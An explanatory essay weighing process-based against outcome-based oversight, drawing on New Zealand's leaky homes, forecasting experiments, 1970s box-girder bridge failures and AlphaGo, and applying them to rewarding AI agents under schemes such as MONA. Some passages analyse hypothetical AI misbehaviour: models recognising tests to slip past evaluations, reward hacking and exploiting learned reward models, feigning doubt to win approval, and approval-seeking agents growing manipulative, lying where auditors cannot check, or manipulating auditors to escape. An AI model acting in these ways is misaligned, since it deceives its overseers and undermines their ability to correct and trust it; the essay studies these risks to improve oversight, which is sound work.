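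*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) explains how prescriptive and performance-based building codes can each fail. A prescriptive code fails when its assumptions are wrong. For example, the Christchurch earthquake showed how little people understood the ground under some houses that complied with such codes. A performance-based code fails when builders innovate faster than anyone can test, or when faults take too long to appear.

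New Zealand moved from prescriptive to performance-based rules with its Building Act of 1991. The building industry had objected to heavy regulation since at least the late 1970s, and Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes around the same time, according to Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry*.

Over the following decade, many buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses, with smooth plastered walls and no eaves. Builders covered the walls with continuous panels, often with no gap behind them for drainage, and used untreated timber for the frames. Water got in, as it always had, but it could no longer get out. Zuccollo and Hensen point out that people made these choices at different times and for different reasons, and that each choice removed a defence that had kept older houses sound.

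Most of the affected buildings date from 1994 to 2004, according to *Weathertight homes*, a case study by MBIE, the ministry that handles owners' claims. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), commissioned by the government's building authority, described frames that had largely rotted within two years. Some of the damage was therefore quick but hidden inside the walls. Owners worried about the value of their homes and builders about liability, and many settled their disputes in confidence. Evidence that the rules were failing existed for some time before it reached the people who could change them.

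Estimates of the cost rose as more damage came to light. Hunn and colleagues guessed that repairing a decade's worth of apartments might cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. MBIE cites a 2009 estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for about 42,000 buildings of all kinds, although Zuccollo and Hensen put the number of homes at between 22,000 and 89,000. AUT's *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem* puts the total cost at $47 billion. The trade magazine Build reports that owners had lodged claims for 12,822 properties by January 2021.

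The law made builders, architects and the local councils that had approved the plans liable for bad results. But many firms had closed before anyone established liability, so the councils bore most of the cost and the central government subsidised repairs. A developer who discovers an AI's mistake after retiring the model is in a similar position.

The inquiry recommended more prescriptive official solutions for durability and damp, and a proper procedure for approving alternatives. In 2003 a revised standard stopped builders from using untreated timber in exterior walls, according to a presentation published by the ICC, which develops building codes. The Building Act of 2004 then made the whole system somewhat more prescriptive again.

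The 1991 reform was probably only one cause of the leaks. MBIE also blames the end of the apprenticeship system, the fashion for Mediterranean houses and a building boom. Hunn and colleagues point to pressure to cut costs, weak inspection, and large sites where more than 50 subcontractors might work with nobody in overall charge. Vancouver and North Carolina had similar leaks without New Zealand's Act. The reform may still have been worthwhile overall. Zuccollo and Hensen cite Brent Layton's calculation that the leaks had a net cost of about $1.4 billion in 1991 values, which a productivity gain of 1.8% a year in the building industry would have covered.

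The best evidence for procedures comes from companies that built large numbers of houses to standard designs. Hunn and colleagues found that these houses generally didn't leak in this way, even though the companies worked under the same Act. The houses were also simpler in shape, so the tested details may not be the only reason. Many builders had stopped following a sound procedure, although builders told the inquiry that drainage and proper seals around windows would have added little to the original price.

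The performance-based code required buildings to keep water out, so an article in Building Today fairly defends it on the grounds that no leaky building complied with it. But on the day of approval, an inspector could not tell whether a wall would still be dry in five years. The code specified the right result but gave inspectors too little guidance on how to recognise a wall that would achieve it.

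### People who answer for process or for results

Psychologists have tested this choice by telling some people they will have to justify their process and others that they will have to answer for their results. In most of the earlier experiments, process accountability worked better. People who had to answer for results tended to stick with failing investments and to think in less complex ways. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) points out that nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks for which the experimenters already knew the right answers and the best methods.

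Their own experiment lasted ten months. They trained 1,850 people in forecasting and gave them up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned each person to be held accountable for accuracy, for process, or for both equally. All three groups learned how the questions turned out. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in previous years, such as updating forecasts often, and the other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of how useful each person's written reasoning was.

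The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. These are the scores for each group's average forecast:

| What people answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

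Individual forecasters in the accuracy and process groups did about equally well on early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones, which suggests that it learned more from its results. The procedures themselves may also have been weak. Another group, which was held accountable for accuracy but did not receive the training, scored 0.269, no worse than the trained group, although the training had helped in earlier years.

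The process group was better at explaining itself. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of its comments and 8.2% of the accuracy group's. The changes prompted by the process group's comments usually improved the forecasts, but by no more than those prompted by the accuracy group's. An overseer should therefore be careful about treating a persuasive explanation as a sign of better judgement.

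This is good evidence for rewarding results when they come often. Each forecaster saw about three questions a month resolve with a clear answer. An adviser on ten-year strategies would get none of this feedback during training, so the experiment can't show that results would be the better guide for training that adviser. It does show that a procedure only loosely connected to good results can hold people back.

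Some tasks may suit neither approach. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by one of the same researchers, found that making people answer for their judgements generally didn't help on tasks that depended heavily on chance, and sometimes made the judgements worse. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) write that when conditions keep changing, people can err by sticking too closely to the rules or by straying too far from them. Chang and colleagues describe a flight simulator study in which pilots who answered for results were better at improvising when conditions changed. New Zealand's builders, however, strayed too far when they abandoned drainage gaps.

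### A bridge, a strategy and alignment research

The procedure for designing an ordinary road bridge is well understood, like the one in the tin-can plant, so an overseer should judge the procedure. A better check of the design procedure could have caught the thin plates in the I-35W bridge. A bridge made of a new material is a harder case, because the established calculations may leave out the way it fails.

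Firm strategy is like the research laboratory's work, since the manufacturer has neither timely results nor an agreed procedure to go by. For such work, Ouchi's answer is to choose people with the right training and values. The directors can look at a human adviser's years of education and ask former colleagues, but they would have to trust that an AI's training had given it the right aims.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is closer to strategy than to bridge design. Some of the work, such as writing code for an experiment, has quick and clear results. But a developer also has to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that people are systematically bad at this kind of judgement. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see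 what it does, so they test its honesty, examine its internal activity and experiment on weaker models. They then have to decide what the results imply about how the powerful model would act in that position.

Developers also have to combine evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But suppose half of each test's misses have the same cause, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. Then all five miss together about 10% of the time, and the developer's estimate is too low by a factor of more than 300.

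Giving the research to AI agents could make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Human experts are also an unreliable check, since the safety researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed about which proposals were better.

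In most sciences, later work corrects mistaken conclusions. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake, and some of the harm might be irreversible. The Apollo engineers also had to avoid serious failures, but they knew what each step had to achieve and could monitor it, whereas alignment researchers have no such procedure.

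Ought proposed breaking hard judgements into smaller ones that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that this may not work, because existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a flaw. If so, neither results nor procedures yet justify much confidence in the safety of a very capable model, and a developer has a strong reason to hold back any release that it couldn't reverse.

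### A checklist for choosing

A developer deciding how to reward an agent can ask five questions:

1. Will results arrive while the agent is still in training, and often enough to separate skill from luck?
2. Do those results cover what matters, or could the agent improve them by neglecting something else?
3. Does anyone know which steps lead to a good result, with these materials and in these conditions?
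4. Can the overseer tell whether the agent took those steps properly?
5. Could people undo a failure?

If the first two answers are yes, results are usually the better guide. If either is no but the third and fourth are yes, the developer should judge the procedure. If neither guide is good, the developer can keep the agent's decisions small and easy to reverse while people learn more. If failure would be irreversible, the developer should require sound procedure even when results are easy to measure, as the Apollo programme did. If nobody knows what sound procedure is for such a task, the developer shouldn't proceed.

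Many tasks fall between these cases. Suppose an agent designs a customer database that a growing online shop expects to use for five years. The developer can measure its speed within a day, even with ten times as many simulated customers, but it will take years to learn how easily the shop's programmers can add new features. An agent rewarded for speed might also store each customer's address in several places, which makes some searches faster but can leave some copies out of date when a customer moves.

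Engineers have well-tested rules for much of this work, such as storing each fact once and practising recovery from a backup. An experienced reviewer can check in an afternoon whether the agent followed them. No rule predicts which features the shop will want in its fourth year. The shop can replace a clumsy database at some expense, but it can't recover lost customer records it never backed up.

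The developer could therefore have a reviewer check the structure and the backups first, and reward speed only among designs that pass. The reviewer might allow a second copy of an address if the agent explains how the database will keep both copies the same. The agent's guesses about features that nobody can foresee should count for little in the reward. The shop could start with a small share of its customers so that the design is still easy to change.

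## What the process-based alternative gives up

The reviewer of the shop's database gives the agent little credit for guesses about features that nobody can foresee. Some of those guesses may be right, and an agent that learned from five years of results might get better at making them. Judging steps in advance gives up this kind of learning. It also takes a great deal of the overseer's time, and the overseer rejects some good work because they can't recognise it.

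### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that commentators almost unanimously said no human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version, recalls in an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it.

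Suppose strong players had graded each of AlphaGo's moves during training. The figures are illustrative.

| Move | Overseer's grade | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reply | 0.8 | 52% |
| Move 37 | 0.2 | 56% |

Ordinary training plays each game to the end, so the extra wins gradually make move 37 more probable. Under MONA, those wins don't count towards the move's grade. Whenever the agent tries the move, its grade of 0.2 is below average, so the algorithm makes it less probable. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

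Go is a favourable case for learning from results because the reward measures winning, which is the player's goal. Elsewhere, a strange strategy with a high score may be brilliant, or it may exploit a fault in the scoring. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 bridge designs that no engineer understands, and 20 of them are better than anything in use. A simulation gives high scores to 18 of those 20, but also to 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 high-scoring designs, or 27%, are better than existing bridges. An overseer who rejects all 67 loses 18 good designs but prevents 49 overrated ones from being built. If the designs were instead for a program that sorts names, where a failure does little harm, the developer would do better to try all 67.

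Overseers can also learn to recognise such moves. Fan Hui had spent months playing against AlphaGo as an adviser to its developers, and he needed about ten seconds to see how move 37 fitted with the stones already on the board. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes how Ke Jie, then the world's top player, opened a game against AlphaGo in May 2017 with a corner move that was rare among professionals but that the program favoured. By then, an overseer might have approved the move. But players had learned its value from finished games, which take hours. A firm would need ten years to see the result of an equally strange strategy, and could still mistake a lucky result for evidence that the strategy was good.

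### Knowledge that only the agent has

Sometimes an overseer could understand the reason for a step but doesn't know enough about the project to see it. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines that an AI designing an aircraft proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This email may be exactly what the design needs, but an auditor can tell only if they understand a good deal about metallurgy and the design so far.

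The auditor must judge whether an email will help, not just whether it seems reasonable. The agent gains nothing if the aircraft flies, so only the auditor's grades push it towards emails that help. Byrnes concludes that the auditor must be able to pick the one useful email out of 1,000, or even 1,000,000, similar proposals. If 999 out of 1,000 are useless and the auditor grades 2% of those as highly as the useful one, about 20 useless emails earn the same reward, and training does not favour the useful one. Byrnes expects such a project to go worse than if the boss did the work alone, unless the audits become so thorough that the boss repeats much of the work.

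He thinks steps that gather information would suffer especially. In another example, the AI asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. It may already know how, and have learned that such requests earn approval. Auditors can ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but the AI knows things about the project that they don't, and they have experience that it lacks. Training would therefore favour requests that look informative to the auditor, even if they don't resolve the AI's own confusion.

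A developer could penalize false doubt. Before buying the standard, the agent would state its probability that a particular laser is legal, and the developer would score the forecast when the document arrived. On the Brier score, where lower is better, an agent that knows the answer scores 0 if it is honest and 0.5 if it pretends the chances are even. This gives the agent a reason to be honest as long as the penalty outweighs any extra approval for seeming unsure. This scoring works because the answer arrives within minutes, whereas a strategy adviser's doubts about a factory's eighth year would remain unresolved.

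The loss also depends on what the agent can do before this training begins. A language model that has read many engineers' letters may propose useful emails from the start, and the overseer then only has to avoid discouraging them. Byrnes thought there might be no loss, or even a gain, for the AI systems of the time when he wrote. He also worries that his objections may have good answers he hasn't found. The bridge designer can put most of what it knows into a file of soil reports and calculations, but a strategy adviser may rely on hundreds of conversations that the directors never heard.

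### Reading code and running it

In Christiano's example of an AI that writes code for a business, a developer who refuses to train on results loses information, because a reviewer who only reads the code may miss what becomes obvious when it runs. Christiano thinks running the code becomes more important as engineers get better and reviewers become less able to judge their decisions. He fears that without technical progress, developers will often feel pressure to train on results to make their systems work.

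Anyone can still run the code under process-based reward, but the result can affect rewards only for later actions. In the invoice repair, the agent might propose testing an invoice dated 29 February. The overseer grades that proposal before the test runs. If the total comes out wrong, the agent can use that result in its next edit, and the overseer can use it to grade that edit.

The agent still misses some of what it could learn from practice. If one style of code often fails in ways that reviewers can't see by reading it, ordinary training gradually makes that style rarer. With step approval, the style becomes rarer only after reviewers notice the pattern and lower their grades.

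Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which rewards over the next M steps also count. The developer trains the agent to choose the action at step i that makes the average value of this sum as high as possible:

r_I(i) + γ r_I(i+1) + … + γ^M r_I(i+M) + r_A(i+M+1)

The overseer's approval, r_A, now stands in only for what happens after the M steps. If M is 3, an edit can earn credit for tests that pass three steps later, but not for a year without crashes. A larger M generally makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunity for multi-step hacks, as in the camera experiment.

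Bridge designers have less of this kind of practice to lose. In Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*, the forensic engineer Sean Brady points out that structural engineers don't get to build prototypes and fix the faults. They find out whether their assumptions are right by building a bridge that people will use.

### Working for applause

An agent that learns to seek the overseer's approval would be like a consultant who wants the client to like a presentation, whereas an owner will do whatever improves the company's profits.

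Byrnes expects such an agent's explanations to grow more elaborate over time, then become manipulative, and finally include false statements where the auditors can't check. Karnofsky replies that a habit of making proposals look better than they are won't lead to an AI catastrophe. Byrnes tends to agree, and considers the habit much less bad than manipulating the auditors into helping the AI escape. This leaves aside the separate dispute over whether long-term aims could form anyway. It should also only partly reassure a city, because a badly designed gusset plate can kill people even if the AI that argued for it never escapes.

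Judging each step separately can make an agent more candid about its mistakes. If the bridge designer notices at step 40 that it used the wrong truck weight at step 12, admitting the mistake can't lower the reward for step 12, which is already final, and the overseer will probably approve of the admission. If the whole design were going to be graded later, the admission might lower that grade. But the agent has no reason to look for old mistakes unless the overseer also rewards looking.

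Overseers can protect themselves by checking the work before they read the argument for it. A second engineer could calculate the strength of a plate from the drawings alone and then compare the answer with the agent's. The board has no equivalent calculation for a factory abroad. It could ask another adviser to argue against the factory, but it might side with the more persuasive adviser.

### The overseer's time and the competition

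Suppose a bridge design takes 2,000 steps, and an engineer needs ten minutes to grade each one. Grading one design takes 333 hours, and grading 1,000 training attempts takes about 167 working years. Engineers could audit a random 2% of the steps, which would take a little over three working years. The developer could also train a model to imitate their grades, which would take even less of the engineers' time, but the agent might learn to exploit the model's errors.

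Ought concedes that past experience in AI is evidence against supervising process. Early systems for recognising images and processing language had a designed structure, but developers replaced them with systems trained end to end, meaning that an algorithm adjusts every part together to improve one final score. The structured systems did much worse on standard tests, and Ought said nobody knew how to make them competitive. It also thought that AI companies had better tools for training on results and preferred to do so even where it worked less well.

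Ought expects this pressure to continue because a developer can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it. A process-based system might withstand this pressure if one part reviewed every proposed change and rejected those that would leave a component without a clear role. But Ought thinks a system can drift away from this arrangement more easily than towards it.

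Byrnes compares a company whose head insists on process-based supervision with a rival that uses whatever methods make its AI most powerful. He thinks the cautious company would be at a severe disadvantage once AI became advanced, and he doubts that its AI could do anything significant.

The rival has no results from a bridge's fortieth year to train on either. It can still train on construction costs and a simulation, and sell cheaper bridges for decades before their faults appear. Customers who compare prices would choose the rival, so the careful developer needs buyers or regulators to require sound procedure from everyone. Ought suggests that future laws might help, perhaps modelled on existing rules about the transparency of algorithms. It also expects people to switch to process-based methods for the most important uses if early advanced systems cause trouble and the methods are ready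 by then, but with bridges the trouble may come too late to help the careful developer.

### When the procedure itself is wrong

Even an overseer with unlimited time can approve every step of a bad design if the procedure is wrong. Engineers discovered such a problem with steel box girders, long hollow beams made of thin plates, with steel strips called stiffeners to keep the plates from buckling. Within four years, five bridges of this type failed during construction. The table is based on the account by Engineers Ireland.

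| Bridge | Date | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Danube Bridge, Vienna | November 1969 | 0 | Cooling in the evening put too much pressure on the bottom of the girder |
| Milford Haven, Wales | June 1970 | 4 | An internal plate over a support was too weak |
| West Gate, Melbourne | October 1970 | 35 | Workers removed bolts to flatten a buckle in a girder with too little strength to spare |
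| Rhine bridge near Koblenz, West Germany | November 1971 | 13 | The bottom of the girder buckled near a joint between stiffeners |
| Zeulenroda, East Germany | 1973 | 4 | Plates and stiffeners were probably inadequate |

West Gate failed largely because people did the work badly. The two halves of one span didn't line up, so the crew put 51 tonnes of concrete blocks on the higher half to lower it. The load caused a buckle, which the crew tried to flatten by removing bolts. The span fell after they had taken out 37. The official inquiry, quoted by Museums Victoria, put most of the blame on the designers, who had "failed altogether to give a proper and careful regard" to structural design. *Contractual lessons from construction failures* (Charrett, 2009) reports that the inquiry found many errors of arithmetic and engineering principle that nobody had caught. An overseer could have found those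 errors by repeating the calculations.

Milford Haven is better evidence of a faulty procedure. The plate that failed there was a diaphragm, which closes off the inside of the girder above a pier. According to Engineers Ireland, designers didn't know how complicated the behaviour of diaphragms was, and the design codes reflected this. A British committee of inquiry under Alec Merrison found that the only relevant code was inadequate for such a bridge, according to Structurae, a database of structures. Structurae also reports that the diaphragm was half as thick as the design required, so the code may have been only part of the cause.

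The stronger evidence comes from other bridges. Engineers used the committee's new interim rules to check 51 road bridges in service in England and 37 that had not yet opened. Charrett reports that 32 of the bridges in service and 28 of the unopened ones needed strengthening. In March 1972, the government told Parliament that engineers had checked 35 bridges with traffic restrictions and that 15 fell short (Hansard, 1972). The two counts may cover different bridges, but both are too high to blame on carelessness at one firm.

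A bridge that fell short of the new rules would not necessarily have collapsed. The minister responsible called the risk very slight, and most of the strengthening added no more than 12.5% to the steel. Newspaper articles questioned whether the rules were valid. But the old procedure had let designers use smaller safety margins than they realised.

Suppose an AI agent had designed the Milford Haven diaphragm, and an overseer had graded each step against the code of the time. The agent would have earned full approval for a plate that was too weak. If the overseer had also rewarded economy, training would have made a stronger plate less likely. The agent might then have repeated the error in every bridge it designed.

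An overseer can guard against some of this by asking whether the procedure covers the case. The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Structural design failures* discusses Ronan Point, a tower block that partly collapsed in 1968. Designers of large-panel concrete buildings had relied on a code written mainly for beams and columns cast on site, which gave little guidance on connecting panels. Many had never asked whether it was the right code. An agent's first graded step could be to list how its design differs from those the code was written for. This step would have identified the panel connections, but it might have missed the diaphragm, since nobody knew that diaphragms behaved differently.

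### Changing the procedure after a late result

Late results can still improve an agent's work if people use them to change the procedure. After a failure, this takes three steps:

1. Investigators find out what failed and which part of the procedure let it through.
2. Engineers rewrite that part and check existing bridges against the new version.
3. Overseers use the new version to grade the steps of future designs.

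The agent that designed the failed bridge gets no new reward, so training gives it no incentive to hide faults from later inspectors. If a rule says inspectors must be able to see the cables, the agent earns approval for leaving them exposed when it makes the drawing, whatever an inspector later finds. But if the developer keeps only the models whose old bridges pass inspection, it is selecting by results, and it may keep the models that hide faults best.

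Engineers can discover a design error before a bridge collapses. If they had recalculated I-35W's load rating, including the gusset plates, when its deck was thickened in 1977, they could have found the error thirty years before the bridge fell. An inspector who noticed a bowed plate could have prompted the same calculation. With a full log of the designer's steps, engineers could also have seen whether anyone had calculated the strength of those plates. They might then have required that calculation for every gusset plate and checked every other bridge by the same designer.

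The firm can do something similar if the board plans for it before building the factory abroad:

1. Record the reasons. The adviser writes that wages abroad should stay at least 30% lower for five years and that tariffs should stay below 5%, and says how confident it is in each.
2. Commit in stages. The firm rents a small plant for two years before it decides whether to build a large one.
3. Set a date for review. After two years the board compares the reasons with events, whatever the profits are. If tariffs have reached 12%, it reconsiders the factory even if a lucky year has hidden the problem.

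If the adviser has been too confident about tariffs in eight of its last ten plans, the board can learn this before it knows whether the factories made money, and can require the adviser to consider a wider range of tariffs next time. However, a plan may be poor even if all the reasons given for it hold, because everyone may have overlooked something else.

Stages can also cost more than they save. Suppose the large factory has a 40% chance of failing, which would lose the firm $40 million. Building it immediately has an expected loss of $16 million. A trial costs $3 million and reveals three quarters of the failures in advance, without wrongly rejecting any good factory. The expected loss falls to $7 million: $3 million for the trial and $4 million from the failures it misses. But the trial also delays a successful factory by two years. If such a factory would earn $5 million a year, the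 delay adds an expected $6 million, for a total of $13 million, and the trial is still worthwhile. At $8 million a year, the total is $16.6 million, so the firm should build immediately.

### When revision comes too late

British officials revised their bridge rules quickly. The government appointed Merrison's committee in December 1970 and received the interim rules in July 1971, thirteen months after the Milford Haven collapse. The minister partly closed 42 bridges and delayed the construction of 61 others before anyone could estimate the cost (Hansard, 1971). At the end of 1972, 19 bridges still had traffic restrictions because they had yet to be strengthened (Hansard, 1972).

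Not everyone learned the lesson in time. After the Milford Haven collapse, the owner of the West Gate Bridge asked for an independent check because the same firm had designed both bridges. But according to Charrett, the designers themselves commissioned an associated company to do it. An interim report in September 1970 warned of excessive stress in some joints, and the bridge collapsed in October, before the final report arrived. The Koblenz bridge fell four months after British officials received their new rules. East Germany kept the Zeulenroda collapse secret, and the news came out only after the Berlin Wall fell.

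People can also lose a lesson they have learned. Charrett notes that the inquiry into the Quebec Bridge collapse, some sixty years before West Gate, had already shown the need for independent review. *Merrison Revolutionised Design after 1970 UK Box Girder Collapses* (2018) argues that later codes oversimplified the committee's rules. Other lessons have lasted. Firth writes in *Learning from history* that British bridge engineers still use the committee's system of independent checks.

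These bridges failed before they opened. A fault that takes decades to appear would spread much further, especially if one AI did a large share of the design work. The number of bridges that share a fault is

n × (d + r)

where n is the number the agent designs each year, d is the number of years before the fault appears, and r is the number of years people then take to revise the procedure. If an agent designs 500 bridges a year, the fault appears after ten years and the revision takes two, then 6,000 bridges have it. A developer can reduce n, or have several teams use different methods, so that one mistake affects fewer bridges. Both measures cost money long before anyone knows whether they were necessary.

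A lesson may be out of date by the time the firm learns it. Where a single failure would be irreversible, as with the release of a dangerous AI model, improving the procedure afterwards may not help.

### Better reviewers and larger steps

Reviews more thorough than one person's quick opinion would recover some of what step approval loses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could hold tournaments between proposals or carry out whole research projects, provided they don't use the real outcome of the agent's action. An AI assistant could also help an auditor judge the email to the bolt supplier by reading the project's entire history. Byrnes accepts that slow, AI-assisted audits would reduce the loss but doesn't think they would eliminate it.

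Such assistants are most useful when people can easily verify what they find. An engineer can check a report that joint U10 has no strength calculation, but a prediction that competitors will respond to the factory with a price war only gives the board another opinion to weigh. AI models have done poorly at choosing between research proposals, which is a reason for caution about such predictions. An assistant that is a copy of the adviser will also probably share the adviser's blind spots.

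As reviews improve, the developer can make each step larger. At first a step might be one plate of a bridge, and later a complete joint or span. The overseer might grade an unusual plate poorly when seeing it alone, but grade it well after seeing its purpose in the complete joint. If a whole game of Go were one step, the overseer could see who had won, and the agent could learn move 37.

Larger steps also leave more room for a hack within one, so the developer should test how large a step the reviewers can check reliably. It could insert 40 errors into old bridge designs and have engineers look for them. If they find 38 when they review one joint at a time but only 25 when they review a whole span, each step should cover no more than a joint. No one has a comparable set of ten-year strategies with known errors. For the firm, the largest step the directors can judge well may be the two-year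 trial plant.
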